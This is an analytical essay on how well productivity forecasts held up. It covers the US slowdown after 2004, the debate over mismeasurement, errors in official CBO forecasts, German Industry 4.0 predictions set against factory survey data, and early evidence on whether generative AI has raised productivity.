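The slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis could not have started it. *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014), by John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, dates the slowdown in labour productivity and TFP growth to the middle of the 2000s. Fernald also concludes that the preceding boom was not an illusion created by housing and finance, because the slowdown did not follow the housing bubble across states and was not confined to the industries the bubble had inflated. It was concentrated in industries that produced information technology or used it intensively, where growth had sped up in 1995.

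Fernald interprets the slowdown as a return to normal after about a decade of exceptional gains. Retailing shows how such gains can run out. Suppose modern stores are 30% more productive than old ones and replace a tenth of the old ones each year. Output per hour in the industry rises by about 2.7% a year for ten years. Growth then stops because no old stores are left to replace. Productivity stays 30% higher, but a forecast that assumed continued growth of 2.7% a year would be far too high.

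Information technology also contributed less. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), by David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, estimated that making and using the technology added about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1995–2004 and only about 0.6 in 2004–12. This 0.9-point fall is more than half of the total slowdown.

Information technology's contribution to growth depends on how much is spent on it as well as on technical progress. According to Gordon, computer prices fell 31% a year in the late 1990s, twice as fast as before, yet computers remained about 1.3% of spending in the business economy. Bradford DeLong's *Productivity Growth in the 2000s*, written after the stock market crash, argued that demand for information technology was so responsive to price that falling prices would raise its share of spending and strengthen its effect on growth.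 But business spending on information technology had already peaked as a share of GDP in 2000.

Gordon's explanation is that the most important inventions had already had their effect on productivity. Between 1860 and 1900 inventors produced electric light and motors, the internal combustion engine, modern chemicals, the telephone and indoor plumbing, and firms and households spread and refined them for decades afterwards. On his account, computers caused a much shorter burst of productivity growth, because offices could replace their typewriters, paper catalogues and filing cabinets only once, and had done so by about 2000. *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon, 2014) predicted that labour productivity in the whole economy would grow 1.3% a year for the 25 to 40 years after 2007.

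Actual growth through 2019 was close to this forecast, making it one of the better ones of the period, but assuming that recent growth would continue would have given a similar forecast. The history of past inventions explains the slow growth after 2004 well, but it is a much weaker argument that nobody will invent anything comparable before 2047. Gordon later bet Erik Brynjolfsson that growth would be slow in the 2020s.

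### Did the statistics miss the gains?

Some people in technology doubted that growth had slowed. Smartphones, free maps, search engines and online video spread during the same years that measured growth was poor, and a free service adds little or nothing to GDP. If the benefits left out of the statistics were growing, the slowdown might be a measurement error.

US output per hour grew 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 and 1.3% a year in 2005–15. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson calculated that this 1.5-point gap compounds to about 17% over eleven years, so GDP in 2015 would have been roughly $3 trillion higher without the slowdown. Mismeasurement could fully explain the slowdown only if the statistics missed $3 trillion a year in benefits that did not exist in 2004. Syverson collected published estimates of what internet services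 were worth to users beyond what they paid, and the largest was less than a third of that amount.

He also noted that productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology. If the missing output had come from the industries that make and deliver digital products, those industries would have had to grow at several times the measured rate.

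Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) reached a similar conclusion by correcting the statistics directly. Official price indexes missed much of the improvement in computers and related equipment. But the United States made more of that equipment during the boom than afterwards, so correcting the error raised measured growth more before 2004 than after, which made the slowdown slightly larger.

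Krugman points out that earlier statistics also left out most of the benefit of falling infant mortality and cleaner air, and he doubts that the unmeasured gains are larger now. He asks whether broadband has made more difference than the washing machine, which about one in five American households had in 1920 and nearly all had, or could use, by 1970.

A forecast of faster productivity growth is about measured output, and that growth slowed after 2004. Free services may still be worth a lot to the people who use them, because GDP was never meant to measure how much people enjoy things. Someone who says they get thousands of dollars' worth of pleasure from online video each year may be right.

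### What official forecasters missed

Official forecasters initially failed to predict the acceleration. In early 1997 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) still expected the economy to grow a little over 2% a year, but it grew more than 4% a year for the next four years. According to Gordon, forecasters had recently believed that such rates were impossible even for a few quarters.

Forecasters raised their long-run projections just before the recession. In November 2000 the St. Louis Fed (2000) reported that the CBO expected the economy's potential output to grow 3.1% a year in 2001–10. It warned that some readers would find this too pessimistic, because the CBO assumed no further rise in productivity growth. In August 2000, The Christian Science Monitor's *End of the boom-bust economy?* had found no prominent economist forecasting a big slump in the next year or two. A recession began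 in March 2001, though it was mild.

| Projection | Projected | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real GDP growth in 2002 (early 2001) | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Real GDP growth, 2002–11 (early 2001) | a little over 3% a year | about 1.8% a year |
| Output per hour over the next decade (around 2001) | 2.25% to 2.5% a year | about 2.4% a year in nonfarm business |
| Potential output of nonfarm business, 2000–15 (2005) | 3.43% a year | 2.45% a year, as later re-estimated |

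The GDP figures come from 2001 CBO testimony. The productivity range is less certain because it comes from *What Does Greenspan Know?*, an article by the advocacy group FreedomWorks, which attributes the range to the CBO and the White House budget office. Greenspan told Congress that the range was conservative.

The productivity projection was very accurate, partly by luck. Growth was much faster than projected until 2004 and much slower in 2005–08. It then jumped in 2009 and 2010, when firms cut jobs faster than their output fell. From 2011 to 2019 output per hour grew only about 1% a year. The GDP projection failed mainly because people worked far fewer hours than the CBO had expected, after two recessions and with an ageing workforce.

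The 2005 projection in the last row, which the CBO made at about the time the boom ended, also overestimated productivity growth. CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP* calculates that later revisions lowered estimated potential output in 2015 by 13.3%, and attributes almost half of that to fewer hours of work. Much of the rest reflects slower growth in output per hour.

These errors affected policy. In January 2001 the CBO projected a ten-year budget surplus of $3.1 trillion outside Social Security. It had raised its growth assumptions since the previous July, which added $1.1 trillion to the total, according to CBPP's *CBO Assumes Faster Economic Growth than It Had Previously* (2001). The surplus never appeared, though tax cuts and wars were major reasons. The CBO's report had warned at length that its figures were the middle of a wide range, as the Congressional Research Service's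 *Uncertainty in Budget Projections* notes.

In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007), Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams studied how economists' long-run productivity forecasts changed in the 1970s and 1990s. The forecasts very closely fit a simple rule in which forecasters move their estimate of trend growth part of the way towards actual growth whenever the two differ. This is reasonable when nobody can tell a new trend from a few good years, but it guarantees that forecasters will be late at every turning point.

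Recent productivity growth is a poor guide to future growth, even without a dramatic turning point. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson used US labour productivity growth in each ten-year period since the 1940s to predict growth in the following ten years. Growth in the earlier period explained less than 1% of the variation in later growth, and the equivalent figure for TFP was about 2%. The periods overlap and the data cover only about seven separate decades, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger.

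At both turning points, the average growth rate since 1947 would have been a better forecast than the rate of the most recent period. Output per hour grew about 2.2% a year from 1947 to 1995. As a forecast for 1995–2004, that average would have been 0.8 percentage points too low, while the 1973–95 rate would have been 1.5 points too low. For 2005–19, the average since 1947, by then about 2.3%, would have been 0.8 points too high, while the boom's rate would have been 1.5 points too high.

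## Industry 4.0 in Germany, 2011 to 2025

In 2011, during the slow years after the computer boom, German engineers and officials announced a new industrial revolution, "Industrie 4.0", at the Hannover trade fair. *Industrie 4.0 konkret* (Pfeiffer and Huchler, 2018) describes the many studies, pilot projects and model factories that followed. People named earlier industrial revolutions in hindsight, but Industrie 4.0 had a name, public funding and dated forecasts before most factories had changed anything. Nearly all of those forecast dates have now passed.

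### What the label covered

The "4.0" places the new technology after steam, electric mass production and the electronic controls that factories began installing around 1970. The next step was to come from "cyber-physical systems", meaning machines, parts and products with built-in computers and network connections. *Industrie 4.0* (Bauer, Schlund and colleagues, 2014) describes the full vision, in which software would route each order through a chain of suppliers, reserve the necessary machines and materials, and arrange delivery.

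In October 2012 the founding working group published its recommendations, *Umsetzungsempfehlungen für das Zukunftsprojekt Industrie 4.0*, in which Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig (2012) called Germany the world's leading supplier of factory equipment. The country therefore hoped to gain both by running better factories and by selling the equipment to everybody else. This meant that forecasts by promoters of Industry 4.0 were partly advertising for German equipment.

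The best-known list of Industry 4.0 technologies comes from a 2015 report by the Boston Consulting Group, an American consultancy. In it, Rüßmann, Lorenz and colleagues named nine: data analysis, more flexible robots, simulation, linked company software, networked sensors and machines, cybersecurity, cloud computing, 3D printing and augmented reality (glasses that show a worker instructions, for example). They acknowledged that manufacturers already used many of these. The revolution was supposed to come from connecting them, much as the large gains from electric motors came from rearranging the factory.

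Industry 4.0 covers so many technologies that its progress is hard to assess. A firm that buys a 3D printer for prototypes can count as having started the transition, but hardly any firm can say it has completed it.

### The forecasts of 2014 and 2015

BCG's *Industry 4.0 Lifts Automation and Mass Customization to New Levels* (2015), the press release for the report, has the most quoted numbers. BCG predicted that German manufacturers would gain €90 billion to €150 billion in productivity over five to ten years, equal to 15% to 25% of production costs excluding materials ("conversion costs"), or 5% to 8% including them. It also expected about 390,000 more jobs, an increase of 6%, and about €250 billion of investment within ten years.

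The year before, Bauer and colleagues at one of Germany's Fraunhofer institutes for applied research had interviewed experts for BITKOM, the digital industry's trade association, and estimated that Industry 4.0 would raise value added in six industries by 1.7% a year, or €78 billion by 2025. According to the industry figures in BITKOM (2015), value added would rise by about 30% between 2013 and 2025 in both mechanical engineering (from €76.8 billion to €99.8 billion) and chemicals (from €40.1 billion to €52.1 billion).

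*Digital transformation of industry* (2015), by the German consultancy Roland Berger, estimates that Germany would gain €425 billion by 2025 in a good scenario and that 17 European countries would lose €605 billion in a bad one. The German figure is about five times BITKOM's because it is a running total, whereas BITKOM's is the extra value added in the single year 2025. If BITKOM's gain grew by the same amount each year for twelve years, its running total would be about €470 billion, close to Roland Berger's figure.

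PwC, another consultancy, surveyed industrial companies, which expected their productivity to rise by more than 18% within five years. About a fifth of them had digitised their main processes, and 85% expected to have Industry 4.0 solutions in all important divisions five years later.

| Forecast | Gain | When | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bauer and colleagues | €78 billion | 2025 | Extra value added that year, six German industries |
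| Roland Berger | €425 billion | by 2025 | Extra value in Germany, all years added up |
| BCG | €90–150 billion | 5 to 10 years | Savings on German manufacturers' costs |
| PwC | over 18% | 5 years | Productivity gain that surveyed firms expected |

General Electric had made a similar forecast for the United States in 2012, under the name "Industrial Internet". Its economists calculated that an extra 1 to 1.5 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise average US incomes by 25% to 40% of their 2012 level over 20 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the economists assumed the extra growth and gave little reason to expect that much.

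The German economics ministry paid for a more careful review of about 29 of these studies, *Industrie 4.0* (Wischmann, Wangler and Botthof 2015). It found that the studies widely agreed on a large potential gain, about €153.5 billion over five years, but that very few had examined the cost of the investment. In those that had, most German companies expected to spend far more in the medium term than they would gain in sales. The reviewers suspected that PwC's adoption figure (83% in the version they used) was more a wish than a realistic estimate, and criticised PwC for not explaining how it measured digitalisation.

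The German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, devoted a chapter of its 2015 annual report to the country's weak productivity growth. It attributed much of the weakness to fading gains from outsourcing and to the hiring of many less productive people who had previously been out of work, and networked machines would not do much about either.

### What BCG meant by "1 percent"

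BCG also promised "growth of about 1 percent in GDP" in its release, and readers have interpreted this very differently. The software vendor iBASEt told its customers that Industry 4.0 would contribute 1% a year to GDP for ten years. That would leave GDP more than 10% higher by 2025, a gain of roughly €300 billion a year.

The release itself supports a much smaller number. It puts manufacturers' extra revenue at about €30 billion a year, "or roughly 1 percent of Germany's GDP". The 1% is that revenue as a share of GDP, not an extra percentage point of growth.

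It is unclear whether the €30 billion is a one-time increase in annual revenue or a further increase each year. BCG's job forecasts only make sense if the increases accumulate. Going by BCG's own investment figures, German manufacturers had revenues of about €2 trillion, so a single increase of €30 billion is about 1.5%, which could not create 6% more jobs while productivity was also rising. BCG's follow-up study, *Man and Machine in Industry 4.0* (Lorenz, Rüßmann and colleagues, 2015), explicitly assumes that manufacturers' revenue grows by an extra 1% each year.

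Even then, the effect on GDP growth is well below one percentage point. Revenue includes the cost of materials and parts, but GDP includes their value only once, where they are produced. BCG's two cost percentages imply that materials are about two thirds of manufacturers' costs. If a third of the extra €30 billion is value added, Industry 4.0 would raise GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. If the €30 billion never accumulates, the effect is a one-time increase of at most 1% of GDP. Quoting BCG for an extra 1 percentage point of annual growth therefore overstates its forecast at least threefold.

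### A job forecast that could go either way

By September 2015, BCG estimated that the net gain would be 350,000 jobs. Lorenz and colleagues worked with 20 industry experts to estimate how ten uses of the technology, such as self-driving factory vehicles and repairing machines before they break down, would affect 40 groups of jobs. They expected 610,000 jobs to disappear in assembly and production and 960,000 to appear elsewhere. About 70,000 of the new jobs would be for industrial data scientists and 40,000 for "robot coordinators".

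The central forecast was one of nine scenarios, which differ in how much extra revenue Industry 4.0 brings and how widely firms adopt it. The table gives the net change in German jobs by 2025 in each scenario.

| Extra revenue growth | 30% adoption | 50% adoption | 70% adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% a year | +130,000 | −40,000 | −180,000 |
| 1.0% a year | +530,000 | +350,000 | +200,000 |
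| 1.5% a year | +950,000 | +760,000 | +600,000 |

In BCG's model, employment is highest when adoption is lowest, because adoption raises productivity, which removes jobs, but does not affect revenue. In the scenario with the most jobs, Industry 4.0 makes revenue grow 1.5% faster every year even though most firms are not using it. That is hard to believe, and it means that whether the forecast shows job gains or losses depends mostly on a growth rate BCG chose.

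Lorenz and colleagues also said they were forecasting only the part of employment due to Industry 4.0, not total employment, so the employment statistics can't prove the forecast right or wrong.

### Who made the forecasts

Most of the forecasters had something to sell. BCG's *Industry 4.0* advertises the firm's Industry 4.0 consulting to manufacturers, and its *Time to Accelerate in the Race Toward Industry 4.0* combines a survey on adoption with a description of the model factories where BCG's clients can try the technology. Deutsche Telekom, Infineon and SAP, which stood to sell networks, chips and software to manufacturers, helped pay for the BITKOM study. General Electric planned to become one of the world's ten largest software companies by 2020, but by the end of 2018 it was trying to spin off its industrial software business.

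The ministry's reviewers also had a conflict of interest, though a milder one, since they worked for a public programme that funded Industry 4.0 projects. They surveyed 53 experts, mostly through the programme's own mailing lists, and warned that this probably made the answers too favourable. The experts expected returns to exceed costs after about six years, so the reviewers concluded that investment would soon pick up.

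A seller's forecast can still be accurate. Salesmen of electric motors promised factories lower coal bills, and they were roughly right. But the incentive to sell affects which numbers reach the public. A consultancy gets more attention when it forecasts a large gain within a few years, and clients who fear falling behind are more likely to contact it. BCG's release warned that "winners and losers will emerge" within five to ten years, and Roland Berger presented its projected gain for Germany alongside the loss that threatened Europe. The cautious parts of the same documents got much less publicity. Bauer and colleagues, for example, wrote that the benefits would change industry gradually rather than arrive as a sudden revolution.

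### How far the factories got

The best evidence on adoption comes from another Fraunhofer institute, the Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (ISI). It has surveyed German manufacturers since 1993, and its recent surveys cover a representative sample of about 1,600. In 2015, 2018 and 2022, ISI asked them about seven digital technologies, which it sorts into three fields:

- management software, for planning production and for handling product data from design to disposal
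- wireless communication between people and machines, such as tablets that control equipment or screens that display work instructions
- systems close to the cyber-physical ideal: near-real-time control of production, automated internal logistics, and digital data exchange with suppliers and customers

A factory scores 0 if it uses none of these technologies, and otherwise 1, 2 or 3 according to how many of the fields it is active in. A factory active in all three fields scores 4 if it has two of the cyber-physical technologies and 5 if it has all three. ISI calls this a "readiness" index, which is a fair name, because even a factory with the top score may be far from having machines that organise their own work. The index leaves out 3D printing and simulation.

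Lerch and Jäger (2020), in *Industrie 4.0 quo vadis?*, compared the first two of these surveys.

| Share of German factories | 2015 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-users (score 0) | 23% | 14% |
| Basic users (1 to 3) | 61% | 68% |
| Leading group (4 or 5) | 16% | 18% |
| Average score | 1.84 | 2.06 |

The average score rose 12% in three years, but most of the increase came from factories with low scores. Factories with fewer than 50 employees improved by about a third, from 1.24 to 1.64, while those with more than 250 went from 2.98 to 3.20. The simpler technologies spread fastest. The share of factories using mobile devices to operate machines rose ten percentage points to 29%. Near-real-time production control and automated internal logistics, which are much closer to what forecasters were describing in 2015, stayed at 25% and 27%.

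PwC's respondents expected about 85% adoption by roughly 2019. In ISI's 2018 survey, 18% of factories were in the leading group and 68% still scored 2 or less. The two surveys measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but that difference can't plausibly explain the whole gap.

Progress then slowed further. *(r)Evolution 4.0* (Lerch, Jäger and Horvat, 2024) reports that the average score rose only 5% between 2018 and 2022, or 1.2% a year, compared with 3.8% a year in the previous period. Firms added hardly any of the most advanced applications.

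For the 2022 results, ISI also created a panel by linking the answers of firms that had taken part in several surveys. A panel shows changes in individual firms that averages from separate samples can hide. If ten factories each gain a point and eight each lose one, for example, the average barely moves. In ISI's panel, a fairly small number of firms had made nearly all the progress, while most had stagnated and a noticeable share had gone backwards. *Digitalization and De-Digitalization* (Lerch, Horvat and colleagues, 2026) found this decline mostly among small and medium-sized companies.

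Christian Lerch, who leads the research, attributes this to the burden of upkeep. According to Fraunhofer ISI's press release on the results, *Digital revolution or evolution?*, digital systems need more continual adjustment and investment after installation than older equipment does, and smaller firms could not always manage it. (The release attributes the 12% and 5% growth rates to small and medium-sized firms, but ISI's bulletins give them for all of manufacturing.) Forecasts of adoption usually assume that a firm keeps a technology once it has it. The adoption curves for electric motors gave no reason to doubt this, but firms may not always keep software that needs continual maintenance.

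Industry's own surveys give a more favorable picture. In a recent Bitkom survey, 48% of German industrial companies said they used digital twins, which are virtual models of a product, process or plant, and 43% said they used 3D printing. These figures can be consistent with ISI's results because a company can answer yes if it has one digital twin in one department, which will not do much for the productivity of the whole company.

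### Output, productivity and jobs since 2015

German factory production peaked around the start of 2018 and by 2024 was about a tenth lower than in 2015. Value added held up better because manufacturers moved towards more expensive products and services, and after adjusting for inflation it was a few percent higher in 2024 than in 2015. About 7.5 million people worked in manufacturing in both years, but they worked slightly shorter hours in 2024. Output per hour therefore rose by about 5% in nine years, or a little over half a percent a year, compared with around 3% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2025 value added and employment both fell again, so output per hour changed very little. The exact figures shift with each revision of the national accounts, but revisions are unlikely to show rapid growth.

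BCG forecast that Industry 4.0 would raise productivity by 15% to 25%, measured on conversion costs, by 2025 at the latest. Spread over the full ten years, that is 1.4% to 2.3% a year on top of the growth that would have happened anyway. Output per hour is not quite the same measure, but the two should move together because wages are a large part of conversion costs. The total gain in output per hour, from all causes, was about a third of the low end of BCG's range. For even the low end to be right, German factories would have had to become about 9% less productive without Industry 4.0.

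BITKOM's forecast was no more accurate. Mechanical engineering and chemicals were among the three manufacturing industries in which BITKOM expected the largest percentage gains, and both produced less in 2024 than in 2015. Industry 4.0 could still have given them a 30% gain if other factors had more than offset it, but nobody has shown that this happened.

German manufacturers added roughly a quarter of a million jobs between 2015 and 2019, mostly because of strong exports, so BCG's employment forecast might have looked nearly right after four years. By 2024 those jobs had gone. BCG was right that Industry 4.0 would not cause mass unemployment, but so few factories adopted its advanced technologies that this is weak evidence about how they affect jobs.

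The €250 billion investment figure is impossible to check because no official statistic separates spending on Industry 4.0 from other spending on machines and software.

### Firms that did gain

Individual companies report large gains. Rüßmann and colleagues describe a virtual machine tool, developed by Siemens and a partner, that cut set-up time on the real machine by as much as 80%. The benefit to the whole factory depends on how long set-up took before. If a machine spends a tenth of its working hours in set-up, an 80% cut frees 8% of its working hours, which is useful if there are orders to fill them. In a hypothetical example, Rüßmann and colleagues also expected a typical component maker to cut its labour, operating and overhead costs by 30% in five to ten years, with about 35% more investment.

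Horvat, Kroll and Jäger (2019), in *Researching the effects of automation and digitalization on manufacturing companies' productivity*, used ISI's 2012 survey to look for productivity gains across many firms. Automation was generally associated with higher productivity. Digital technologies had some positive effects of their own, but only when certain preconditions were met. The researchers concluded that factories were digitalising in small steps, as they had when adopting steam and electricity, and that adding digital technology to production did not by itself make it more efficient. The data come from very early in the period, so they don't show what more advanced systems achieved later.

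Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Lerch and colleagues found in the panel that a firm's labour productivity and sales growth significantly influenced how far it progressed with Industry 4.0. As with computers, firms that were already doing well may have bought more of the technology, which would exaggerate its apparent effect. The firm-level evidence is consistent with real gains in well-prepared companies, and I expect some, but it does not support a gain of 15% to 25% across all of Germany's factories.

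### The pandemic, the energy shock and the 20-year defence

Defenders of the forecasts can point to bad luck. The pandemic closed factories in 2020, gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and demand for German exports was weak afterwards. Weak demand lowers measured productivity when firms keep skilled workers they will need later. If a factory's new systems let each worker make 5% more, but orders fall 10% and nobody leaves, output per worker falls 10% and the productivity figures don't show the improvement.

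The pandemic, expensive energy and weak demand must explain part of the poor productivity figures, especially in chemicals and other energy-intensive industries, but they are less convincing as an explanation for the whole disappointment. Near-real-time production control and automated logistics had already stopped spreading between 2015 and 2018, before the pandemic, when demand was strong and energy was affordable. American factories had cheap gas and a healthier domestic market, yet their output per hour has also barely grown since the early 2010s, despite General Electric's hopes.

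Fraunhofer ISI attributes the slowdown in adoption after 2018 to the pandemic, because smaller firms lost sales and postponed investment. That is plausible for factories, but across the whole economy digitalisation sped up during the pandemic and stalled later. The index in *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft in Deutschland*, published by the Mannheim economic research institute ZEW, rose from 100 in 2020 to 108.1 in 2021 and 110.5 in 2022, then fell to 108.6 in 2023. Much of the early rise may reflect offices and home working, so the index does not refute ISI's explanation, but it suggests that the pandemic was not the only obstacle.

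The adoption surveys also weaken the J-curve defence, which holds that uncounted investment in software and training hides the gains at first. That defence assumes firms are investing heavily, but ISI found that most were making no progress in adoption.

BCG's forecast of €90 billion to €150 billion had a deadline of five to ten years. Michael Rüßmann also said in the 2015 release that the full shift "might take 20 years to reach fruition", or until 2035. That was sensible, and the history of factory electricity supports it, but it applied to the full shift, so it is not a defence of the forecast.

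Judging by ISI's numbers, even 2035 looks early. The average factory scored about 2.16 in 2022. It would reach 4, the lowest score in the leading group, in the late 2040s at the 2015–18 pace, but only near the end of the century at the 2018–22 pace. Adoption rarely proceeds at a constant pace, and cheaper or better technology could speed it up considerably, but firms' plans do not yet suggest a surge. *Humanoid robots, AI & co*, a trade article, reports that 27% of German industrial companies want to spend more on Industry 4.0 in 2026 than in 2025, 50% want to spend the same and 20% want to spend less.

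The same article quotes a call for "a new chapter in Industry 4.0" with digital twins, AI and eventually humanoid robots. BCG's 2015 list of nine technologies included neither humanoid robots nor language models. If AI makes German factories much more productive by 2035, somebody will probably credit Industry 4.0 and call the 20-year forecast correct. A fair test would count only gains from the technologies that the forecasters named at the time.

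## Generative AI, 2022 to 2026

Generative AI means models that produce text, code, images and other work on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The dates for most forecasts about it have not yet arrived, but statisticians now have nearly four years of data to compare with them.

The technology has improved very quickly, but its effect on the economy is much harder to find. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) reports that the length of software task a model can complete in half of attempts has been doubling every several months. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites recent AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems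 in mathematics, as a sign that the technology is speeding up research.

### The national figures

The table shows annual growth in output per hour from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December.

| Period | Nonfarm business | Manufacturing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Long-run average | 2.2% (since 1947) | 2.0% (since 1987) |

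Productivity has clearly grown faster than in the previous business cycle, and output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. But growth of 2.3% a year is almost exactly the average since 1947 and well below the 3% of 1995–2004. Manufacturing contributed almost nothing to this growth. That is only weak evidence against a contribution from AI, which is mostly used in offices, but it differs sharply from the 1920s, when the surge was in manufacturing.

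The quarterly figures are much noisier. The bureau first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, then revised this to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. An annual rate shows what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. The rise within the quarter itself was about 1.2%, revised from 0.9%. Nearly all of the revision came from higher output. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that GDP growth for the quarter was revised from 3.4% to 4.3%. Growth in output per hour over the whole year was revised much less, from 2.1% to 2.4%.

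Some of the quarter's strength may also have been temporary. James Hamilton attributes most of the improvement over the previous quarter to growing stocks of unsold goods, based on the first GDP estimate (*U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, Econbrowser, 2026). These goods count as output, so they raise output per hour even if nobody buys them.

The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, a year earlier, had also been 4.9%, according to The Productivity Institute, a British research body. The consultancy Capital Economics took it as a sign that AI was bringing lasting benefits well beyond the value of data-centre investment. The bureau now calls the 2026 figure the highest since 2020, so it must have lowered the 2025 one at least slightly. Its other figures imply that growth averaged only about 1.3% a year over the next two quarters, so by spring a claim of an AI boom based on that one quarter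 would have looked premature.

### Is AI behind the faster growth?

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter, but one volatile quarter is little reason to change the conclusion. They still expect AI's effects on productivity to be large and persistent.

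The timing suggests that generative AI did not start the recent rise in productivity growth. Output per hour in the business sector grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% in 2005–22, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). ChatGPT was a few weeks old at the start of that period, and hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around it by then.

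Output per hour also rises when firms work their existing staff harder in a busy period, the effect that Robert Gordon deducted from the late-1990s boom. The San Francisco Fed publishes a series for total factor productivity (TFP) that removes this effect, called utilisation, along with the effect of extra equipment. Frey cites growth of just 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. (He calls the measure labour productivity, but the series he links to is TFP.)

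In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster show that output per hour has grown faster than this adjusted TFP series since the pandemic. They also estimated the probability that the United States has entered a period of high productivity growth, using a model in which trend growth switches between a high rate and a low one and usually stays at each for years. For the end of 2025, the probability was 57% using output per hour, but only 21% using adjusted TFP. Staff at the St. Louis Fed used a similar method on TFP data and got 25% for early 2026, according to the bank's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*.

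Abdelrahman and Foerster reran the model with data only up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The results were uncertain then too, and the odds of a boom were again higher for output per hour than for TFP. This is a good reason not to rule out a boom now, despite the low TFP odds, but it is only one precedent. The model also does not identify causes, so even a 95% probability of a boom would not show that AI was responsible.

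Comparing industries should help identify what caused productivity growth, as it did for computers. Soto and colleagues grouped industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services. But the pattern across the groups has been fairly stable over time, and the gap should have widened after 2022 if AI were the reason for the faster growth.

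Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries using more AI tended to have faster productivity growth. But a few industries accounted for most of the national pickup, and AI adoption explained little of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between the two, but found gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

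### The case that AI is already visible

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Output per worker in the sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, grew 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7% since 2010.

The information sector employs only 1.8% of workers but produces roughly 5% of US output, and a sector's weight in national productivity depends mostly on its share of output. An extra six percentage points of productivity growth in the sector would therefore add about 0.3 points to national productivity growth, or about two-thirds of the 0.46 points that computers added in the late 1990s.

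The sector includes data centres, which contain a lot of expensive equipment and employ very few people. Output per worker therefore rises as companies build more of them, even if AI has not made anyone's work more efficient. The sector was also already growing unusually fast when the series began, and one good year could be noise.

In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, uses a baseline model to estimate that AI raises productivity. The results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. This is a serious limitation because sceptics dispute that date.

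Erik Brynjolfsson made the boldest claim, writing in the *Financial Times* that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", the upward part of the productivity J-curve. His colleague Andrew McAfee quotes the article and agrees with it in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026). But McAfee also reports that Daniel Rock, Brynjolfsson's co-author on the J-curve, thinks the AI now showing up in the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to appear yet.

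Rock and the Federal Reserve economists largely agree about generative AI. They disagree about whether older kinds of AI contributed to the pickup, and nobody has convincingly shown that they did. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Rock co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so they have a stake in the answer, as the Industry 4.0 consultants did.

### How much firms use AI

Estimates of adoption differ enormously. The trade publication TechInformed reports three that Federal Reserve staff compared:

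| Survey | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau, end of 2025 | Firms that use AI | about 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for work | about 41% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Share of the labour force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |

All three figures can be right. Most firms are very small, and larger firms are generally more likely to use AI. If the 18 largest firms out of 100 used AI and employed 78% of the workers, the Census and Atlanta Fed figures would match, even if many of those workers never used it themselves. The Fed staff also point to differences in wording, to executives and employees knowing different things, and to people's wish to seem up to date. The Census figure is rising, and Gowder notes that more than 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026.

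Productivity depends more on how deeply workers use AI than on how many use it. Suppose 40% of workers use AI and it saves each of them 3% of their time. If they put all the saved time to good use, national output per hour gets a one-time rise of 1.2%. Repeating that gain every year would require more people to start using AI or existing users to save more time.

Most evidence suggests that use is still light. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) tracks use by occupation and task and calls it "widespread but shallow". Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, based on a survey of executives. The executives said AI had raised productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from new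 products and higher demand, and less from cost cutting.

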